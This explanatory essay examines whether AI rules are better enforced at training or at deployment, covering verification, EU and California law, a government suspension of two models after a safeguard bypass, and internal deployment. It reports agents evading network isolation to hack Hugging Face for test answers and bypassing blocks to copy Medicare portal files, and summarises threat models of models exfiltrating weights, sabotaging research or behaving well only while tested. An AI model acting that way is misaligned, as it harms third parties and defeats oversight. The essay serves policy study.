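# Enforcing AI rules at the training stage and at the deployment stage

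## The two stages, and what it takes to enforce a rule at either

A rule on advanced artificial intelligence can apply when a developer trains a model or when someone deploys it. A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer sets these numbers by running data through specialized chips for a long time. Deployment is everything people later do with the finished weights.

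A training-stage requirement, such as a duty to report a training run or get approval for it, applies before or during the making of a model. A deployment-stage requirement applies when someone puts a model to use, usually when the developer releases it to people outside the company. A regulator needs different evidence for each, because evidence of training comes from chips, power bills and paperwork, while anyone can try a released product.

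### One model, from pretraining to later updates

Developing a large model begins with pretraining, the long first run that creates the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count AI development as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, a threshold they chose to roughly match what the leading developers do. That many chips need a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needed for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. So an outsider can often see a building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but not the computation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that satellite images show the rough scale of a data center, but the general-purpose hardware inside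 could be doing many different things.

The developer next uses shorter rounds of training, called post-training or fine-tuning, to shape how the model behaves and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Nothing about the building changes when post-training starts. The developer may also keep a version without the refusals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research.

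The company's staff may then use the model for some time before any customer does. A developer's own use of an unreleased model is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper describe privileges that such a model can have and a customer's chatbot never would, including access to the company's private code and the ability to launch new training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable unreleased models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Customers can't complain about or review these models, and rivals can't compare them with their own, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses or is required to tell them.

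Testing overlaps with both training and deployment. The developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities and sometimes bring in outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer decides which version of the model these evaluators see and how much access they get, and everyone else has to wait for a published summary.

Once a model is released, more people can study its behavior. If the developer sells access, the weights stay on computers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, but users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all examine the answers. Baker and colleagues list some limits of this testing. Testing a public product reveals nothing about large uses that are not public. A dishonest developer might give testers different answers, though Baker and colleagues think it may be difficult to recognize them. And a model's behavior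 alone does not establish how it was trained.

The alternative is to release the model's weights openly, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Outsiders can then study the model itself as well as its answers. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and neither the developer nor a regulator can readily see what people do with them.

Models also keep changing. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidelines, further development by the original provider belongs to the same model's life cycle, both before and after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. That threshold may be too high. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that its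 lawyers had seen institutions materially change what open-weights models could do by fine-tuning them with modest data and nowhere near a third of the computation. Outsiders may notice a new version name or a shift in a public model's answers, but Kwon and Casper argue that models inside the company tend to change continuously, with no release dates to separate versions.

### The public stage comes last

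AI rules are easiest to enforce when a model is released, but by then the capability already exists. Training comes earlier but happens in private. Much of the difficulty of enforcing AI rules comes from these two facts.

In its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the evaluation organization METR argues for acting early. Before release, a thief can take the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, and the public may not know that the model exists. METR also notes that a company can end the risk of misuse through a public service by taking the service down, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights remain. METR calls testing before release likely necessary, but argues that it comes too late to deal with these risks.

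Moving every rule to the training stage would leave a different gap. Harack and colleagues give the example of computer security, where a defender and an attacker may ask a model the same question. The model cannot tell them apart without knowing the setting, so only a rule on use, not one on how developers build the model, can allow the defender's use and forbid the attacker's.

### A legal duty at each stage

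The European Union's AI Act contains a training-stage requirement. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets a certain condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. In practice, the condition is that training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), currently 10^25. Because the duty also applies when the condition "will be met", it can begin during training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a developer should usually know that it will cross the threshold before it does. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

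According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models that someone places on the EU market, and it excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that point. A company that trains a very large model and never sells it in Europe could therefore argue that it owes no notice under the Act. But Kwon and Casper read the Act's language on putting a system into service for one's "own use" as suggesting that it reaches internal deployment. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, also count a model's life cycle from the start of the large pretraining run. There is little practice to settle the question, since the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers.

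California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an example of a rule that applies at deployment. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is enforced by the state's Attorney General (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Checking that the report exists is simple because the model's release shows when the report is due. The same section also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but no public event shows the Attorney General when that requirement has become relevant.

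### Four steps of enforcement

The authority must first know whom the rule binds. At release this is usually easy, since a company that sells a model has a name and an address. Before release it can be the hardest part of enforcement. Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act requires covered developers to register, while SB 53 does not. A federal bill from September 2025 would let regulators request code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which company to ask. Even with a register of developers, the authority would still have to find out which models each one holds.

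The next step is detection, which means noticing that a violation may have happened. It can start from anything, such as a satellite image, an unusual power bill or a tip from an employee. Verification means checking that a declaration made by a developer or state is true and complete. A failed check is one way to detect a violation, but an authority can also detect one by someone who never declared anything.

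Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these terms. Baker and colleagues use "verification" for all the work of finding rule-breakers, which they divide into four checks. Two test whether the activity a developer or state declared happened as described and whether it complied with the rules. The other two look for undeclared work in known data centers and for whole clusters of undeclared chips. Compute is declared if someone has reported the chips' owner, location and use to the authority, and undeclared otherwise.

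Baker and colleagues add that the four checks together are about as strong as the weakest of them, because a violator who wants to escape will choose the route with the lowest chance of getting caught. Suppose an authority catches 90 percent of false declarations and 20 percent of hidden clusters. It will catch about 20 percent of careful violators, and better checks on declarations will not raise that rate. This approximation leaves out anyone who spreads a violation thinly over several routes, and it assumes that cost does not push the violator toward a riskier route.

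A large grid connection and heavy cooling are reasons to ask what a building is used for, but they don't prove a violation, since it may be running an ordinary service such as email. The authority also has to show who is responsible, which may mean deciding between a cloud provider and its customer, or between a company and the government behind it. For unclear findings, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating measures, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the chips. They also borrow a practice from nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation. If the rules make refusal itself an offense, the authority can act without proving what the chips computed.

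Last, the authority has to respond while a response can still change something. Harack and colleagues separate four moments: the developer acts, it commits itself to an account of what it did, someone checks the account, and someone enforces. Delay can enter between any of them. The checker often has no power to punish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, mainly refers apparent violations to states through the UN Security Council. How much delay is tolerable depends on the rule. An authority that wants to prevent a model from existing has to act before the training run ends. If customers reach a model over the internet, an order to withdraw it can still do some good weeks later. With open weights, a response comes too late once people have copied the files.

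### Three kinds of violator

How hard these steps are depends heavily on who is breaking the rule. The easiest case is a known developer that under-reports, for example by declaring a smaller training run than it carried out. The authority knows who the company is and where its data centers are, so it can demand records, question staff and install equipment.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, separate from the chips, that looks for training hidden in a data center whose owner has declared only inference, the running of finished models. Many chips training one model in step give the power draw a regular rhythm, which the detector searches for. Over a long run, the test caught most disguised training within a day. The strongest disguise the researchers found still escaped about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computation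 to train the model equally well. These results are better than Harack and colleagues' earlier work suggested, since they had written that even detailed power data could not yet reliably show what kind of work was running. However, the later study addresses a narrower question, detecting one form of training inside a declared workload.

The meter is useless against a private developer the authority has never heard of, because there is no known building to put it in. Somebody first has to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has tried to do this from public sources. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. In a separate search for large sites only, it identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the total. The 4.5 million chips without a named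 owner include 1.12 million that it attributes to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. At 10,000 chips a site, 4.5 million would fill 450 sites, which is an upper limit on what is missing, not an estimate. Satellites can help find big facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* puts their reliable range at above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip), and warns that they might fail below that.

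An unknown private developer still buys or rents its chips and gets its power from other companies. In a country that wants the rule to work, the law can compel those companies to disclose their records.

A state that hides a project can withhold the help of the grid operator, the cloud company and the courts, and it decides whether foreign inspectors may enter. It may even accept power meters at every data center it has declared and train the model at an undeclared site, where nobody will install a meter. Insiders may report the project, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Other governments are left with satellite images, intelligence sources and analysis of the power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes off-grid generation in that analysis,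 since the state might not draw the power from its public network.

An honest state has a related problem. Harack and colleagues observe that it is often easy to show that something exists but hard to show that it doesn't. A government can open every site it has and still not prove that there are no others. Accounting for chips helps because they are physical and finite, so the more of them a state can account for, the smaller any hidden project can be. Secret chip production would make the count unreliable, though Harack and colleagues note that the money and people a country puts into known production are not available for hidden production.

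## Enforcing a rule when a model is released

Developers want customers, so they announce their models and tell people how to use them. An authority that enforces a rule at release therefore does not need to look for hidden buildings or count chips. It has to notice the release, confirm that the released model is the one testers examined, test it, and, if the results are bad, order the developer to change, restrict or withdraw it. Outsiders can notice most releases and run many tests without help, but they usually need the developer to confirm which model they are testing, and they need whoever runs the servers to carry out an order.

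### Noticing the release

Monitoring public releases mostly means reading announcements, price lists, the model names that developers publish for programmers, and the sites where people post open weights.

Release rules are harder to enforce when a model goes to only a few customers. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Outsiders knew about Mythos 5 because Anthropic announced it. If a developer gave a model to five customers under confidentiality agreements, outsiders would have little to notice, so a rule meant to cover such releases needs to require developers to notify the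 authority.

A regulator who works only from a list of model names could also miss models that are in use under another label. When companies had to stop using the two Anthropic models in June, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that they check aliases, routing and fallback behavior, since their software might still be sending requests to those models.

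### Establishing that it is the model someone tested

Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the file that holds a model's weights. The hash changes if any number in the file changes. If testers record the hash of the weights they examined, anyone who downloads open weights can compute the hash of their copy and compare the two. When the weights stay on the developer's servers, only the developer can compute the hash, and the authority has to trust the result unless it can inspect the servers.

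Testers without access to the developer's internal systems can send the same prompts to the tested and released versions and compare the answers. Models usually generate text partly at random, so testers need many answers to each prompt and have to compare how often each kind appears. A large difference is good evidence that something changed, but testers can't tell from it whether the developer changed the weights, the standing instructions or a filter in front of the model. Matching answers do not rule out a difference that appears only on prompts nobody tried.

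Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and brought it back in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding tasks more restricted. Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding requests would go to an older model. The complaints were anecdotal, and users had to rely on the company for an explanation.

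Matching weights would not prove that the released system is the one that was tested. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on identical weights, they have the same hash, yet Anthropic considered one fit for the public and the other only for selected partners. A useful record of what someone tested therefore has to include the filters, the standing instructions and the amount of computation the developer allows for each request.

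### Testing it

After a model is released to the public, far more people test it than any evaluation team could include. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Three days after launch, the US government acted on a bypass that researchers at Amazon had found.

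An ordinary account shows only what a model does with its safeguards on. To learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, testers need a version without them, which only the developer can supply. Hatheway, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), points out that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements with developers, and that outside groups without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access. She also notes that METR, which gets early access, receives computing credits from the companies whose models it studies. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but it means that testing a regulated company depends partly on what that company chooses to provide.

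Testers also need something to compare a result with. A model's ability to find a software flaw is alarming only if older models can't find the same flaw just as easily. This comparison was the main point of dispute in the Fable case.

### The case for acting at release

There are good reasons to enforce rules at release. The product is public, so a company or a court that doubts a regulator's finding can repeat the test. The regulator can point to actual harm, such as working attack code, whereas enforcing a rule on training means relying on a forecast of what a model of a certain size might do. Universities and companies can train any model they like and have no obligations under the rule until they offer it to others. A company that has released a model also has revenue to lose. An official can check within a few minutes whether it has obeyed a withdrawal order by trying to use the model.

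Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the most strategically important risks of advanced AI come from using a model rather than possessing it, and that policymakers are already shifting their attention from hardware and weights to who may use a model and for what. Anthropic objected to the June order against it, but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

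None of this helps with harm from a developer's internal deployment, which happens before there is a release to police.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic obtain an individual license before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

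Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide that night.

The legal basis was export control law, which governs sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

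Mayer Brown's lawyers call this use of the law novel. Commerce had previously written controls for model weights, but never for a model itself. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the letter applied to the whole world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic itself complied, so the speed of the shutdown shows how quickly a cooperative company can act, but it is little evidence of how the order would have fared against a company that refused and went to court.

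There was little evidence at first. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the problem only verbally. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit code. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carries Reuters' reporting. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government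 had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved it.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order removed little capability, because anyone who wanted it could use another model. Withdrawing a product can prevent only the harm that people couldn't cause with the products still available.

The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable. This makes sense if the aim is to control who uses a capability, because giving a few known users access to a model with fewer safeguards can be safer than letting anyone use a filtered one. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to his account, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for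 and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a withdrawal.

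Part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a bypass has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily an attacker can find it. If Anthropic's tests are sound, the June finding would score very low on the first criterion.

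### Europe's power to withdraw a model, and US plans to vet one

In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, through the provider's interface or, where needed, its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that don't comply with these requests.

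This gives a company more warning than the June order did and a court more to review, but it is slower. It may also be easier to carry out. Developers can roughly tell a customer's country from payment details and internet addresses, whereas Anthropic could not tell citizens from foreigners. Determined users can still get around country blocks. A model withdrawn from the European market would remain on sale elsewhere.

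The United States has moved toward reviewing AI models before release but has not so far required it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to build a voluntary framework, with classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency would administer (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

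This may not be fully voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order, the same government shut down Anthropic's newest models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he did not object to extensive testing but disliked the government choosing his customers. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that the companies complied simply because resisting would have hurt them more.

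CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August but still had not published it by September. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. She points out that export rules on encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length, so that companies knew whether a rule covered them while the government kept its testing methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI. Without a public threshold, a developer can't know when it is breaking the rule, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

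The American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer adopting its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from agency delays, but it also makes enforcement depend on whether the NSA has enough qualified testers during busy periods.

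Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Everything Anthropic did in June depended on the models running on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. It could switch them off, put a new classifier in front of one and limit the other to a list of organizations. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had copies by 12 June, and no letter to Anthropic could have changed what they did with them. The new classifier would not have helped either, because anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave it out.

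An authority still has some options after an open release. It can order the site that hosts the model file to delete it, and cloud companies to stop offering the model as a service. These orders would reduce casual use but wouldn't stop anyone who has already saved the file, a group likely to include the people who most wanted it. Governments can also regulate users. In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors of the American AI Security Act, announced a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. The bill would protect those devices but wouldn't cover any others.

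So the only effective time to stop a dangerous open release is before it happens. Yet Reddie observes that US export restrictions have so far exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain them once they are public. The August framework may repeat the exemption. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework covers only closed models. If that is accurate, the government reviews only the models that it could still withdraw later. Reviewing open models in one country would not bind developers in another, but that objection applies equally to closed models.

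Open release makes matching and testing easier and would give an authority excellent evidence about a model, but the authority could no longer do anything about that model.

### Models change after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model, but a developer can ordinarily update a hosted model whenever it likes. Within three weeks of its launch, for example, Fable 5 got new safeguards that changed which requests it would answer. The government tested that change because it had ordered the model off the market.

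Some companies update their released models constantly. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and updates one of its models several times a day. At two updates a day, a 30-day review would end 60 versions behind the product. Hardly any of those updates would matter for safety, which is why the American AI Security Act calls for a new review only after a "substantial modification". Somebody has to decide what is substantial, and the developer is the one who knows what changed. A regulator can reduce its dependence on the developer by running the same tests on the public model every week and asking for an explanation when the scores change. This would catch broad changes but could easily miss a narrow one.

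In his December 2025 article, Wilf-Townsend is mainly concerned with models that keep learning from each user's work after release, a kind of model that did not yet exist. Such a model could gain a dangerous ability or lose its safeguards while a customer was using it, and there might be as many versions as users. He is clear that this is speculative. If it happened, a test before release would cover only the model's starting point, and responsibility would shift from a few expert companies to many users who know much less about how the model works.

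### More computation than the test used

The same weights can also do more when a user runs them with more computation, either by letting the model reason longer before it answers or by generating many answers and keeping the best. In *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster that draws on earlier work, Caparelli Piochi argues that tests at a fixed amount of computation can't show what a model can do when customers later run it with more. He cites cases where smaller models with extended reasoning beat models fourteen times their size that were running at standard settings. The same effect weakens rules that use training computation to identify capable models.

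A test before release can miss an ability that users find later by making more attempts. Suppose a model produces a working attack in one attempt out of a hundred. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one succeed, so will probably report that the model can't do it. A user who makes 300 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognize a success. The second assumption is realistic for attacks on software because the user can run the code and see whether it works.

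Agents, models that act in many steps with tools such as web search, widen the gap. Caparelli Piochi notes that a single task can involve hundreds of calls to a model. He describes a hypothetical security agent built on a modest model that scores below the danger threshold when testers ask it one question at a time. The same model could do considerably better with a place to run code, access to current reports of software flaws and time to try one attack after another.

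He proposes practical remedies. Developers would declare the maximum reasoning computation a customer can use per call, evaluators would test for dangerous abilities at that maximum, and developers would log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses so that auditors could read it. The logs would help only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which he acknowledges is an unsolved problem.

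A limit per call also does not cap the number of calls, so the 300 attempts above could all fall within it. A developer that hosts the model can at least count an account's calls and investigate unusual ones. With open weights, no host counts the calls, and users can run as much computation as they can afford. That amount rises as computation gets cheaper, so a test on the day of release would have to allow for more computation than anyone can afford at the time.

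## Harm that occurs before release

A powerful AI model can harm people who never bought it or heard of it, even while it is still inside the company. In a January 2025 essay, METR therefore compares AI development with work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where societies require strong security long before anyone uses the results. METR argues that companies' AI safety policies instead follow the pattern of crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs. Testing those products before sale makes sense because the buyer bears most of the risk.

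Besides theft, METR worries about misuse by staff and harmful behavior by the model itself. Employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR adds that the public probably doesn't want a few people secretly deciding how to use a very powerful system. A model with its own goals could sabotage further AI research, copy its weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR warns that this could begin during training.

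METR wants developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, to secure its weights before building anything more powerful, and to publish how they decide whether to continue. It also concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model that nobody knows about. An authority that requires notice of unreleased models might therefore do better to keep the notices confidential.

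### Delaying release while internal use continues

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay in AI Futures Notes by a member of the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that holding back release for longer can make matters worse. While the public waits, the developer keeps using the model and building the next one, so the gap grows between what the company has and what everyone else knows about.

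The argument concerns a company that uses an unreleased model to do its AI research. If that model has goals its makers did not intend, or serves only a small group of people, the successor it builds may inherit those goals or that loyalty. Testing the successor before release would then be too late, and a sufficiently capable successor might behave well until the tests are over. On this view, officials should intervene when the company starts using the earlier model for research.

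Delaying release also prevents outside researchers from studying the model, leads officials and voters to underestimate what AI can do, and keeps the strongest systems in a few hands. The author thinks release to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release.

The essay takes up several good objections. Delaying release probably reduces the short-term risk that criminals will use a dangerous model, though the essay calls the effect over one to five years unclear, because defenders also learn from having access. Release lets rivals use the model to speed up their own research, which the essay considers plausibly the biggest argument against release. Delaying release could also be a first step toward delaying internal use. The essay tentatively advises against delaying release unless development and internal deployment slow down too.

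This argument depends partly on the forecast that models will soon do most AI research by themselves, but part of it holds even if that forecast is wrong. Independent testing mostly begins at release, which is when Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5. An order that only delays release also delays such discoveries, while the company's staff keep using the model.

The author also worried that making developers liable for harm would delay releases without affecting internal deployment, since internal use doesn't cause direct harm. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an internal test.

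### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its security team detected and stopped an AI agent inside its systems, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also tried to cut them off from the internet, but the agents got around this barrier and broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the test. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended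 to release the research model.

In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier behavior was. Testing resumed, and agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

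A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day the company connected its agents to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made this connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. Anyone in government who followed the news could learn of the intrusion five days after it happened and of its source after ten. By then, about eight weeks had passed since the team at OpenAI first noticed something wrong.

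A requirement that applied only at release would never have covered the main model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. Release rules also encourage tests like this one, which OpenAI says it runs to decide which safeguards its products need. A regulator that requires developers to measure dangerous abilities before release should therefore also set rules for containing the models during testing, or the requirement will add to the risk.

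### The Medicare portal

The second incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister gave to parliament, describes an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models and was researching medical spending. When the portal blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks and copied non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government found no sign that the agent had reached personal data.

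OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the model was unreleased.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

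OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the message the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on 24 September.

The government's agency waited 84 days for the email. OpenAI took 55 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell Australia. Different measures would shorten each delay. Better monitoring of the models would have shortened the first. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this was why it had reported another improper access, to a database of the New South Wales crime statistics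 office, within 48 hours (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026)).

A legal duty to report would reduce the 29 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. To shorten the nine days after the email, governments need an office that receives such reports at any hour and knows whom to call, because neither monitoring nor a reporting duty would have helped with that delay.

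### What the law requires for internal use

Some existing rules cover what a company does with a model before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. All three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out the plans, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

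Developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. AI Futures Notes dates the first internal deployment to 24 February and adds that the public still could not use the model four months later.

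Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that the use is safe. The report would generally cover only the company's most capable or riskiest model. Details about threats from the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help people who want to do harm. This is sensible, but journalists and rival companies couldn't check those details, so the regulator needs staff who can.

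AI Futures Notes lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that may delay public release and so widen the gap. This is consistent with Maheshwari and colleagues' account. A developer must finish certain work before selling a model, but the duties on internal use consist of planning and reporting, and nobody outside the company has to approve the model before staff start using it. A company in a hurry can therefore keep using a model internally while it prepares the paperwork for release.

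SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when the agent entered the Medicare portal, but it did not require OpenAI to tell Australia. The RAISE Act does not take effect until the start of 2027.

### Treating internal deployment as deployment

A regulator that finds release too late and training too hard to police could intervene between the two by treating a model's first internal use as a deployment. It could then impose the duties that now apply at release, such as testing and a published or confidential report, and use its power to order changes. METR has made a similar recommendation, to test models before widespread internal use.

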